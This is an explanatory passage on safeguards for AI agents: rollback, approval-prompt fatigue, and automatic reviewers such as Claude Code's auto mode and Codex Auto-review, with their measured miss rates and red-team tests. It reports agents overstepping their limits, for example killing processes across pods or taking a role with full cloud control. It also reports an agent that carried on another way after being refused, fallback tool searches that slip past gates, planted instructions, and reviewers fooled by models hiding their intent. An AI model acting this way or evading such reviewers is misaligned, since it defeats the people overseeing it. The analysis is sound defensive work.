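Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works and found 27 with rollback. None of the 27 reports how often recovery succeeds after corruption or what resources it takes. The reviewers call the count of 27 a scoping estimate, but they deliberately searched for work on rollback and related safeguards, so the count is unlikely to be low because of an inadequate search.

Where compensation does exist, a model can devise it for each task or a developer can declare it in advance. In SagaLLM, a language model plans the task, finds a compensating action for each step and writes the code that runs them. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, keep most of the recovery outside the agent's reasoning. RAC works as follows:

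1. It logs every tool call, with its arguments and result.
2. When a call fails, it retries if the fault looks temporary. If that doesn't help, a model looks for another tool that could do the job.
3. If no alternative works, RAC goes back through the log and runs the compensating action for each completed call, latest first.
4. It adds a report of what happened to the agent's context.

The shop could declare `restore_account` as the compensating action for `close_account`, either in the harness's settings or in the tool's MCP description. It can also specify where to get the compensating call's arguments, such as taking the account ID from the original call. If nobody has declared a compensating action, RAC has a model choose one.

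Chang and Geng tested four language models on planning puzzles about family gatherings. In one, a traffic accident disrupted a plan at 1:00 pm. DeepSeek R1 then sent a driver to the airport, where he had already arrived at 12:40. An agent that loses track of completed actions can't compensate for them reliably, which is a good reason to keep the log outside the model. Chang and Geng credit SagaLLM with avoiding such errors, but they report individual cases without success rates. The puzzles involve no real bookings or payments, so they don't test whether a compensating action works on an outside service.

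Perera and colleagues compared the two systems on problems that included failures the instructions didn't mention. They ran each problem three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Problem | Plain agent | Agent told to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily, and retrying works | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines fail permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
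| The third of three flight bookings always fails, so the agent must cancel the other two | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight problem is closest to the shop's saga, and all four approaches failed it in every run even with GPT-5.4, a stronger model. But the plain agent with GPT-5.4 solved the permanent-failure problem in all three runs, so some of RAC's advantage disappears when the model improves.

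SagaLLM's main weakness was replanning. When an unexpected fault broke its plan, it compensated and started again. On the problem with permanent failures, in an extra test without limits, it used 5 million tokens and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. SagaLLM's published code did not run properly, so Perera and colleagues repaired it, and the repairs may have caused some of its trouble.

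The comparison also provides little evidence about declared pairs, because a model chose RAC's pairs in the runs shown in the table. With pairs declared by hand, RAC scored the same on the two machine problems, and Perera and colleagues report no such run for the flights. The experiment therefore supports working back through a log instead of replanning. The reason to declare pairs is that staff can review and test them before a customer's money depends on them.

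### Compensations that fail or do harm

RAC has three design choices that would cause trouble in the shop. The first is its assumption that a tool without a known compensating action has no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this because many harmless operations, such as printing text, have no opposite. But sending an email has no opposite either, so RAC could report a complete rollback even though a customer had received a false message. Waghmare and Sufi's rule, which puts unknown tools in R4, is safer here.

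RAC also rolls back everything the agent did, including steps that were right. Its published procedure stops at the first compensating action that fails and reports the error to the user. In the father-and-son case, if restoring the account failed, the refund would not be reversed either. A safer procedure would record the failure, continue with any compensating actions that don't depend on the failed one, and give staff a list of what remains to be undone.

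RAC's search for an alternative tool could also bypass a gate that refused the original call, as could following Progent's advice to try other tools. The harness has to report refusals separately from faults, and every alternative has to pass the same gates as the original call.

A compensating action can also time out. If the shop refunds a wrong charge and gets no response, it again doesn't know whether the money has moved, and retrying could refund the customer twice. The refund therefore needs its own idempotency key. Zhu and colleagues' system also won't undo a step while a later step that depends on it is in effect or may still be in progress. Undoing steps in reverse order doesn't guarantee this, because a call that seemed to fail may take effect later.

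Compensation can hurt people even when it works. On a Thanksgiving planning problem that RAC solved without compensation, SagaLLM made 137 compensations on average. In a simulation this wastes only time and tokens, but with real bookings each compensation could result in a fee and a confusing message. The shop can let the agent restore closed accounts automatically, because a needless restoration does little harm. Charging a customer again should require both her consent and a decision by staff.

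## Asking a person: approval prompts and warning fatigue

Several of the safeguards described so far leave the hardest decisions to a person. The shop's policy engine prompts staff to approve any refund over $100, and a harness that followed Waghmare and Sufi's classes would show about 680 prompts a day. An approval prompt stops a mistake only if the person reading it notices the mistake and refuses. Research on computer security warnings shows that people quickly stop noticing them.

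### How people tune out warnings

People respond less to a signal as it repeats, even without deciding to ignore it. This is called habituation, and *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments that measured it.

Fifteen people aged 19 to 29 lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour on each of five consecutive days. They looked at 260 images a day, including 40 different warnings that each appeared four times. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the others kept changing, with a red background, a symbol or an animation. Activity in brain regions that process vision fell with each repetition. People's eyes also settled on fewer points, with the average falling from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but by the fifth day the scans showed no significant recovery. Attention declined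 less for the warnings that changed.

The other experiment ran for three weeks on the phones of 102 students. Each weekday they downloaded and ranked three apps from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students had to pass a quiz on this list. The warning always looked the same for 55 students and changed its appearance each time for the other 47. Both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps at first. After three weeks, the rate had fallen to 55% with the unchanging warning and 76% with the changing one.

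The drop came after only about 71 warnings per student, fewer than five a day. Afterwards the students still rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6 out of 7, so they had not forgotten the danger. The 21-point gap between the two groups probably reflects a difference in attention. Students may also have learned that nothing bad happened when they accepted, which would lower the rejection rate even if they read every warning, but that was true of both groups. Staff at the shop will also usually see nothing bad happen when they approve a refund, since 99 in 100 are right.

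People can also miss a change in the content of a familiar prompt. In a 2013 experiment that Vance and colleagues review, people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed at once when its message changed.

People can become habituated to a warning they have never seen. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) reports three experiments, two in the field and one with brain imaging, in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings that resembled them. This can happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart. Giving warnings a different appearance, or requiring a different kind of response, reduced the effect. If the shop's approval prompts look like its new-order alerts, staff may ignore the prompts from the first day.

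### What people do with an agent's prompts

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The company infers that many people approve prompts by reflex and look harder at plans. The figures don't prove this, because most commands are harmless, so someone who read every prompt carefully might also approve 97%, and a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

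Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands in permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automatic reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks commands, stopped 937, or 89%. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the reviewer allowed. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same.

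Anthropic ran this study on its own product and published it in the announcement that made the reviewer the default. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, and people protecting their employer's database would probably check more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it chose when the dangerous command would appear. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already passed 50 prompts may simply have been the ones who clicked fastest.

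Even near the start of a session, testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have paid more attention to their coding task than to the prompt.

Developers describe themselves as more careful than that. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. Three-quarters said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, but a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said there were too many requests to go through them all. People tend to overrate their own diligence, so developers are probably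 less careful than they report.

### Rules that still end in a prompt

People could decide in advance what the agent may do instead of answering prompts one by one. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The assigned task required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. A second group reviewed only the actions that a model did not allow automatically. The third group first wrote a rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

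| Who decides | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Approval rate for overreach prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 34 | 18 | 60% | 40% |
| A model, which asks when unsure | 44 | 10 | 54% | 46% |
| The user's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The rules performed worst because most of them left the decision to an approval prompt. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so 199 of the 245 overreach actions came back to them as prompts, and they approved 133 of those. Only 15 overreach actions ran because of an "allow" rule. Choosing "never" for private information would have blocked two kinds of overreach without affecting the required actions, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" there too. Before the task, people had also said that the assistant should never do certain things, but when it later asked to do them, they approved 24 of 56 requests.

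It isn't clear why people who had written rules approved more. The most cautious people may have chosen "never", which would leave fewer refusals among the prompts. But the blocking figures include everything a "never" rule stopped, and they are still the lowest. People may also have trusted a request more because it came through their own rules. Yan's study can't separate these explanations. It was a short simulation in which a wrong approval had no consequences, and after correction for multiple comparisons only the difference from approving every action remained reliable. Late recruits all went into the rules group, but the result was similar without them.

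People felt equally in control in all three groups, so the shop can't judge its safeguards by asking staff whether they feel in control. It should also remember that an "ask" rule relies on someone paying attention when the prompt appears. If staff already know they would refuse an action, such as refunding an order more than 90 days old, a rule that denies it is safer than asking.

### Approvals over several months

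Yan's participants supervised the agent for a few minutes, while *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers about seven months, in which 400 people repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents on GitHub, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. About half of the reviewers came to approve changes more often, and 28% less often.

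Reviewers became more lenient only towards agents. In January 2025 they approved 31% of agents' changes and 38% of changes written by people in the same projects. By June the approval rate for people's changes had fallen to 29%, and the rate for agents' changes was about 10 points higher.

Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, but the agents may have written better code. All four of the main agents received updates during the period, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. They argue that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, but the two are hard to separate because each reviewer gains experience over time. Comments may also have dropped because reviewers have less to write when they approve a change than when they ask for corrections. The study shows that approval rose as people gained experience, but not that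 they missed more mistakes.

### When more prompts stop fewer mistakes

If attention runs out, every unnecessary prompt makes the necessary ones less useful. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, describes this with a simple formula:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, prompts so far − capacity))

Reliability is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action when asked about it. With a capacity of 25, she stops every dangerous action in her first 25 prompts. Her reliability then falls by two percentage points with each prompt until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and it stays there.

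Suppose the shop agent makes 100 refunds a day for ten days, and 10 of the 1,000 are wrong. A program scores each refund by how suspicious it looks, and an employee reviews those above a threshold. Six of the wrong refunds are among the 25 most suspicious of their day, eight among the top 50, and nine among the top 75. The employee starts fresh each morning and sees the refunds in random order.

| Prompts a day | Wrong refunds she sees | Her average reliability | Wrong refunds stopped | Wrong refunds paid |
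|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 | 100% | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 8 | 87% | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 75 | 9 | 67% | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 56% | 5.6 | 4.4 |

Asking a person to approve every refund lets more wrong ones through than asking about a quarter of them. The best number of approval requests in this case is about 50 a day.

The result depends on the program's scores as well as on fatigue. If the scores were no better than chance, 25 prompts would stop 2.5 wrong refunds and 100 prompts would stop 5.6, so more prompts would always help. The shop should test whether the scores pick out wrong refunds before using them to cut prompts.

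It also depends on the assumption that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake. If the employee performed like Anthropic's testers, stopping 17% of wrong refunds during the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, 50 prompts a day would stop 1.4 of the ten wrong refunds and 100 would stop 1.1. More than eight would get through either way. Helping a fresh reviewer recognise mistakes would stop far more of them than finding the ideal number of prompts.

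Turan ran the simulation on 125 coding-agent actions that a language model had scored for risk. Many of the actions were deliberately hard to judge. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Both failure rates are high partly because the risk scores were poor on these actions. Nobody has fitted the assumed fatigue curve to real reviewers, so the simulation shows only what would happen if the curve were accurate.

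An attacker can exploit the same weakness by burying one harmful request among many harmless ones. In the simulation, when the gate required approval for 88% of routine actions, an attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless requests. When it required approval for 26%, the attack did not succeed until the attacker had sent about 100. A dishonest customer could try this on the shop by opening dozens of trivial cases before the harmful one, which is a reason to limit the number of cases per customer.

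### Designing the prompts that remain

The shop already avoids most prompts by making account closures recoverable and capping small refunds. Evidence is mixed on whether fewer prompts help people judge the remaining ones. Anthropic's testers did worse after many prompts, but in Yan's study people who answered 10 prompts blocked no more overreach than those who answered 18. In the phone experiment, fewer than five warnings a day still caused habituation.

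Grouping related actions also cuts the number of prompts. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest letting the agent finish a unit of work before showing the reviewer all the changes together. In the father-and-son case, one screen with the refund, the account closure and the email would show two different email addresses, a mismatch the reviewer could miss across three separate prompts. This works only if the harness holds back the effects until the reviewer has decided.

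The prompt should describe the effect in plain words. Suppose the agent wants to refund $180 to a customer who placed two orders.

| Prompt that shows the call | Prompt that shows the effect |
|---|---|
| Allow `refund_charge` with charge 88213 and amount 180? | Pay $180 to the customer's card? The shop cannot take it back. She has two orders: a lamp on May 3 and a chair on May 5. The agent treats the chair as a duplicate charge. |

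Staff can detect the mistake only from the prompt on the right. As with previews, the shop's own program should write the description, not the agent. The most important fact should come first, since about a third of the developers in Salerno and colleagues' survey check the file a request names and a quarter focus on the command or title. Salerno and colleagues also recommend showing whether an action can be undone. No experiment covered here compares plain descriptions with technical ones. Yan's participants, who had plain descriptions, blocked 60% of overreach when asked to approve every action, but their tasks differed too much from those of Anthropic's testers for a fair comparison.

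A refusal also needs a clear meaning. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that after he refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on another way, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his limits. The shop's prompt could offer two kinds of refusal, "not this refund" and "no refund in this case". The harness would enforce the second by blocking the refund tool until the case closes.

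Rare, high-stakes prompts should look and work differently from everything else on the screen. This choice has the best evidence, from the phone experiment and *The Fog of Warnings*. For a refund over $100, the shop could use a full-screen prompt with a changing layout and ask the employee to type the amount. It has to reserve this prompt for a few decisions, or staff will get used to it too. Even the changing warnings in the phone experiment lost 11 points in three weeks. The extra effort may also be unpopular, since Mitchell and colleagues note that early evidence suggests users dislike systems that make them rely less on automation.

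Even with good prompts, the shop needs to know whether staff are still reading them. Yu and colleagues suggest flagging reviewers who approve many changes in a row. At the shop, this would flag careful reviewers too. If 1% of refunds are wrong, a perfect reviewer has about a 60% chance of approving any given 50 in a row.

A planted test item is more informative. Mitchell and colleagues propose slipping known errors into an agent's output and treating a miss as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a different task or retraining. Once a day, the shop could show staff a clearly wrong refund that the payment tool will never pay. An employee who stops only half of the wrong refunds has about a 3% chance of catching five planted refunds in a row, so a week or two would expose serious inattention. Anthropic's study shows that planted items can measure attention, but there is no comparable evidence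 that they improve it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the results in performance reviews. Staff who feared a bad score might refuse anything unusual, and honest customers would wait longer for their money.

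## Automatic review and users who switch prompts off

The shop can require its staff to answer approval prompts, but a developer who runs an agent on her own machine can switch them off. In August 2026, Anthropic released figures on how often users of Claude Code do this:

- 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips almost all permission checks.
- 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.
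- 43% have a rule that lets the agent run an interpreter, such as any command beginning with `python`, without asking. Another 5% allow every shell command.

A rule for `python` can allow as much as a rule for everything, because a Python program can delete files, call a payment service or run any other command. Only 49.5% of users had written any rule for shell commands. If the 43% and the 5% are also shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that removed the check. Anthropic says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

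These figures don't show how much danger the users were in. Anthropic recommends the check-skipping mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, and some of the 25% may be such sessions. The 62% includes people who clicked "don't ask again" once. But Grigorev had switched off prompts on his own laptop when he lost his database, and automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

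OpenAI noticed the same behaviour with Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that frustrated users switch to Full Access, a mode without a sandbox. In OpenAI's internal traffic, "a sizable minority" of users allowed all commands beginning with `python`. One settings file let the agent start a second copy of Codex with its checks switched off.

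A strict safeguard that people switch off protects them less than a weaker one they leave on, so both companies added an option to have an automatic reviewer make the decision instead of the user.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a "middle path" between constant prompts and no checks. A proposed action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own allow, ask and deny rules. It suspends broad allow rules, such as the one for `python`, for as long as auto mode is on.
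2. Reading and searching run without review, as do most edits to files in the project folder.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a fast filter. The filter only answers whether to block, and its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking.
4. If the filter flags the action, the reviewer considers the same information again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
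5. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block.
6. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the calls. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and the results because they may contain planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, adding both made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. When the reviewer saw only the calls, it had the fewest misses but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

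The drawback is that the reviewer can't check facts. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up.

The reviewer treats anything the user did not ask for as unauthorised. In a case from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on his own machine. He can still approve the deletion in conversation, but Anthropic says he has to name the action and its target, and that his approval normally covers only that action.

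A user can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push". The reviewer rereads the conversation for each check, so the limit is lost if the harness drops that message when it condenses the conversation. A deny rule in the settings isn't lost this way. It also applies in the mode that skips checks, so it still protects users who have switched off almost all other safeguards.

Anthropic uses auto mode internally and has described some of the actions it stopped. In one long session, the agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of containers) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In another session, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

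### Codex Auto-review

Codex relies first on its sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer handles only requests that would otherwise go to the user, such as running a command outside the sandbox, reaching a blocked website or editing files outside the permitted folders. The reviewer is also a Codex agent, but its only job is to decide on the request. One reason to separate the roles, according to Trębacz and colleagues, is that the main agent is trained to finish the task, so it may treat the need for approval as one more obstacle.

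They illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have answered 720 prompts instead of 3. But the seven refusals don't show whether the 713 approvals were right. Nobody reviewed the other 9,280 actions, which could still have damaged the project folder.

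The Codex reviewer usually receives relevant tool results as well as the tool calls, and it can run its own read-only checks. It can therefore verify facts that Claude Code's reviewer can't, but text planted in those results can also reach it. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning.

After three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, Codex stops the agent's current turn. The user can override a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users make that exception.

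OpenAI recommends changing the sandbox when too many routine actions reach the reviewer, rather than teaching the reviewer to approve them. For example, a user can allow `cargo test` but should avoid a rule that allows every command beginning with `python`.

### How often the reviewers are wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

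| Stages in use | Ordinary calls blocked | Overreach missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then step-by-step reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning removes most false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Changes to its instructions that reduced these errors did more harm than good elsewhere.

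Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. At these rates, auto mode would stop about 8 of the 10 and block about 40 harmless actions (0.4% of 9,990). Only about one block in six would be correct. The filter alone would stop one more dangerous action but block about 850 harmless ones. Forty false alarms are tolerable because the agent can usually retry and find another way to do the task.

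The 17% is uncertain because it comes from so few cases. It corresponds to 9 misses out of 52, and the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for the true rate:

interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

A miss rate of 9 in 52 has a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%, so auto mode might stop 7 to 9 of the 10 dangerous actions.

Even that range holds only if the 52 cases represent overreach in general. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. The company also used these cases to tune the filter and to choose what the reviewer receives, so the results could look better than they would on new cases.

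OpenAI reported in April that its reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic overreach. OpenAI made up its cases, while Anthropic's had occurred in real work, so this doesn't show that Codex is safer than Claude Code. The Codex reviewer also approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved. Since users approve nearly everything, some of its rejections may have been correct.

### An independent test on ambiguous requests

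*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that leave the target or its scope unclear. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 prompts about deleting code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. In a typical prompt, the user asks the agent to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" when another person's job has almost the same name. The prompts vary in how specific the request is, how many items it could cover, and whether it concerns a test or live system.

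Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the tasks in isolated containers with simulated commands and attempted 253 actions that changed something. For each prompt, a fixed rule determined the list of items the user had authorised. Another Claude model judged every action against this list, and a person who checked 50 of the judgements agreed with 44.

| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
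|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the reviewer judged | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

Ji and colleagues stress that the 81% and Anthropic's 17% are not comparable. Anthropic measured accidental overreach in ordinary work, while AmPermBench deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Telling them apart often requires knowing who owns an item, and the reviewer doesn't receive the results that would show this. It missed most often (94.4%) when the request concerned a single named item, and less often (77.6%) when the request covered a wide range. The reviewer may be reacting more to the size of an operation than to whether the user authorised it, although the mix of tasks explains part of the gap between the two rates.

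Auto mode doesn't review the agent's file edits in the project folder, which made up 36.8% of all actions, but the benchmark probably exaggerates this gap. Of the 51 unsafe edits, 49 came from the tasks about stored files, where a file in the project folder stood in for cloud storage and the agent often edited that file directly. Editing a local file wouldn't delete anything from a real storage service. The gap matters in projects whose files control live systems, such as a Terraform file that a program applies automatically. It is also a reason to keep backups of the project folder, since Anthropic exempts these edits on the grounds that users can review them through version control.

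Auto mode raised the number of tasks completed safely from 38 (29.7%) to 42 (32.8%). Ji and colleagues ran each prompt once in each mode, so a difference of four tasks could be chance. The results apply only to the April version, and Anthropic has since changed the reviewer.

### Tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions to test the reviewer. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never received. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks Anthropic had never received, the reviewer now caught about half of those it had missed before, but it missed about 2% of those it had caught. Apollo designed the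 attacks to defeat the reviewer, so the 7% figure is a poor guide to its miss rate in ordinary work.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested planted instructions at Anthropic's request, running 72 scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the test provides little evidence about Anthropic's reviewer. It provides more evidence about Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, where Auto-review cut the success rate by about two-thirds, from 19.03% with Full Access to 5.83%. The test left out both companies' own browser protections, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Willison (2026) would like to see more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims.

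### Who benefits from automatic review

Anthropic calls a reviewer that misses 17% of overreach a substantial improvement for someone who skips all checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully. Most people probably fall between the two. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, the reviewer stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did, and the company's comparison of harm in production sessions also favoured auto mode.

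Even a careful user usually has no chance to catch an action that auto mode's reviewer wrongly allowed, because she gets a prompt only after repeated blocks or when one of her own rules requires it. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, but when Ji and colleagues tested it only on ambiguous requests, it let most of the unsafe actions through. Users can compensate by writing ask rules for the few commands they most want to check, because these rules still trigger a prompt in auto mode.

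Anthropic's documentation says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's testers found that the automatic reviewer wrongly approved some commands. They add that the reviewer can't be relied on to catch a model that hides its intentions, which could make a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox.

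Despite these cautions, auto mode has become the normal way to run Claude Code. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026. In late September, *Choose a permission mode* still listed manual approval as the starting mode for Enterprise plans, API keys and sessions through other cloud providers. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. By late November, Claude Code started interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode on every plan and provider. Administrators can turn auto mode off. Runs without a person present normally start in manual mode, where Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the operator has arranged for approval.

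OpenAI has been more cautious about defaults. In September, its permissions guide recommended starting with "Ask for approval" for most tasks, and desktop users had to enable Auto-review in the settings before they could select it.

The new default mostly affects people who had left Claude Code's prompts on. Users who had chosen another mode keep it unless they accept a one-time offer to switch, and a command-line option still skips the checks for a single session. As a result, users who had turned prompts off, who have the most to gain from a reviewer, are the least likely to get one automatically. Some careful users now have less control unless they switch back.

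Anthropic has also taken some decisions away from the reviewer. In September, the reviewer could approve a command to delete the user's entire home folder. By November, Claude Code's default was to prompt the user or deny such a command instead of sending it to the reviewer. A fixed rule is safer than a model's judgement for an action this destructive and easy to recognise.

### A reviewer for the shop agent

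Suppose the customer with two orders asks for a refund of her second charge. A reviewer that receives only her message and the refund call would probably allow the call, because it does what she asked. The evidence against the refund is in the order lookup, which a reviewer like Claude Code's doesn't receive. A reviewer like Codex's could receive the lookup, along with any instructions a dishonest customer had typed into an order field.

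The shop can avoid both problems by having its own program fetch the number, dates and amounts of the customer's orders and pass them to the reviewer without any free text. The reviewer's instructions must also state that a customer's request does not authorise an action, because both coding products assume that the user has the right to approve it.

Before relying on the reviewer, the shop should test it on past refunds that staff have since checked. At 100 refunds a day with 1% wrong, collecting 52 wrong refunds would take about 52 days. Even then, the shop's estimate of the reviewer's miss rate would be about as imprecise as Anthropic's estimate for its own reviewer in March.

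## Holding periods, recall and second approvers

An automatic reviewer decides within seconds, using only the information it has at that moment. Sometimes evidence of a mistake arrives a few minutes later, for example when a customer writes again. A holding period, a set delay between approving an action and letting it take effect, gives that evidence time to arrive while someone can still cancel the action.

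If nobody responds, an approval prompt blocks the action, while a holding period expires and lets it through. The shop can therefore hold every email without asking staff to respond to each one, which avoids the habituation that constant prompts cause. But a hold gives no protection if nobody checks it, so the shop should require approval for actions where a mistake would be serious, such as emailing every customer.

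### Emails, bank payments and blockchain contracts

| Hold | Length | What it applies to | Who can cancel | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail's "undo send" | 5 to 30 seconds | Every message from Gmail's own apps | The sender | The message goes out |
| UK payment delay | Up to four business days | Payments the bank suspects result from fraud | The bank | The bank has to pay or refuse by the deadline |
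| Time lock on a blockchain contract | Often two days or more | Changes to the contract | Whoever the contract gives that power | The change can go ahead |

Gmail's undo-send window is long enough for someone to remember a missing attachment. Emails sent through Gmail's API have no such window, so an agent that uses the API has less protection than a person using the app.

Banks have a harder problem, because the person who ordered the payment often still believes in it. In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks people into sending the money themselves. A UK bank normally has to credit the recipient by the end of the next business day, as RPC's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, an opinion by the government's Regulatory Policy Committee, explains. Since October 30, 2024, banks have been able to take longer over suspicious payments. The Financial Conduct Authority,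 which regulates them, sets out the procedure in FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024):

1. By the end of the next business day, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. An unusual payment is only a reason to look further.
2. By the same deadline, it tells the payer about the delay, the reason and any information it needs, unless the law forbids this or it suspects the payer too.
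3. It uses the time to contact the payer, the police or the recipient's bank. The money stays in the payer's account, but he can't spend it.
4. It pays as soon as it is satisfied, and pays or refuses by the end of the fourth business day.

The bank owes the payer any interest or charges that the delay causes, but not the profit on an investment he missed. In a New Zealand dispute over a similar loss, a customer wanted to send $500,000 to buy gold, and his bank refused while it checked for a scam. He said the delay made him pay more for the gold. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme rejected his complaint about the delay, though he accepted $1,500 from the bank for explaining it badly (Banking Ombudsman Scheme, *Fraud check delays well worth the inconvenience, says Banking Ombudsman*, 2026).

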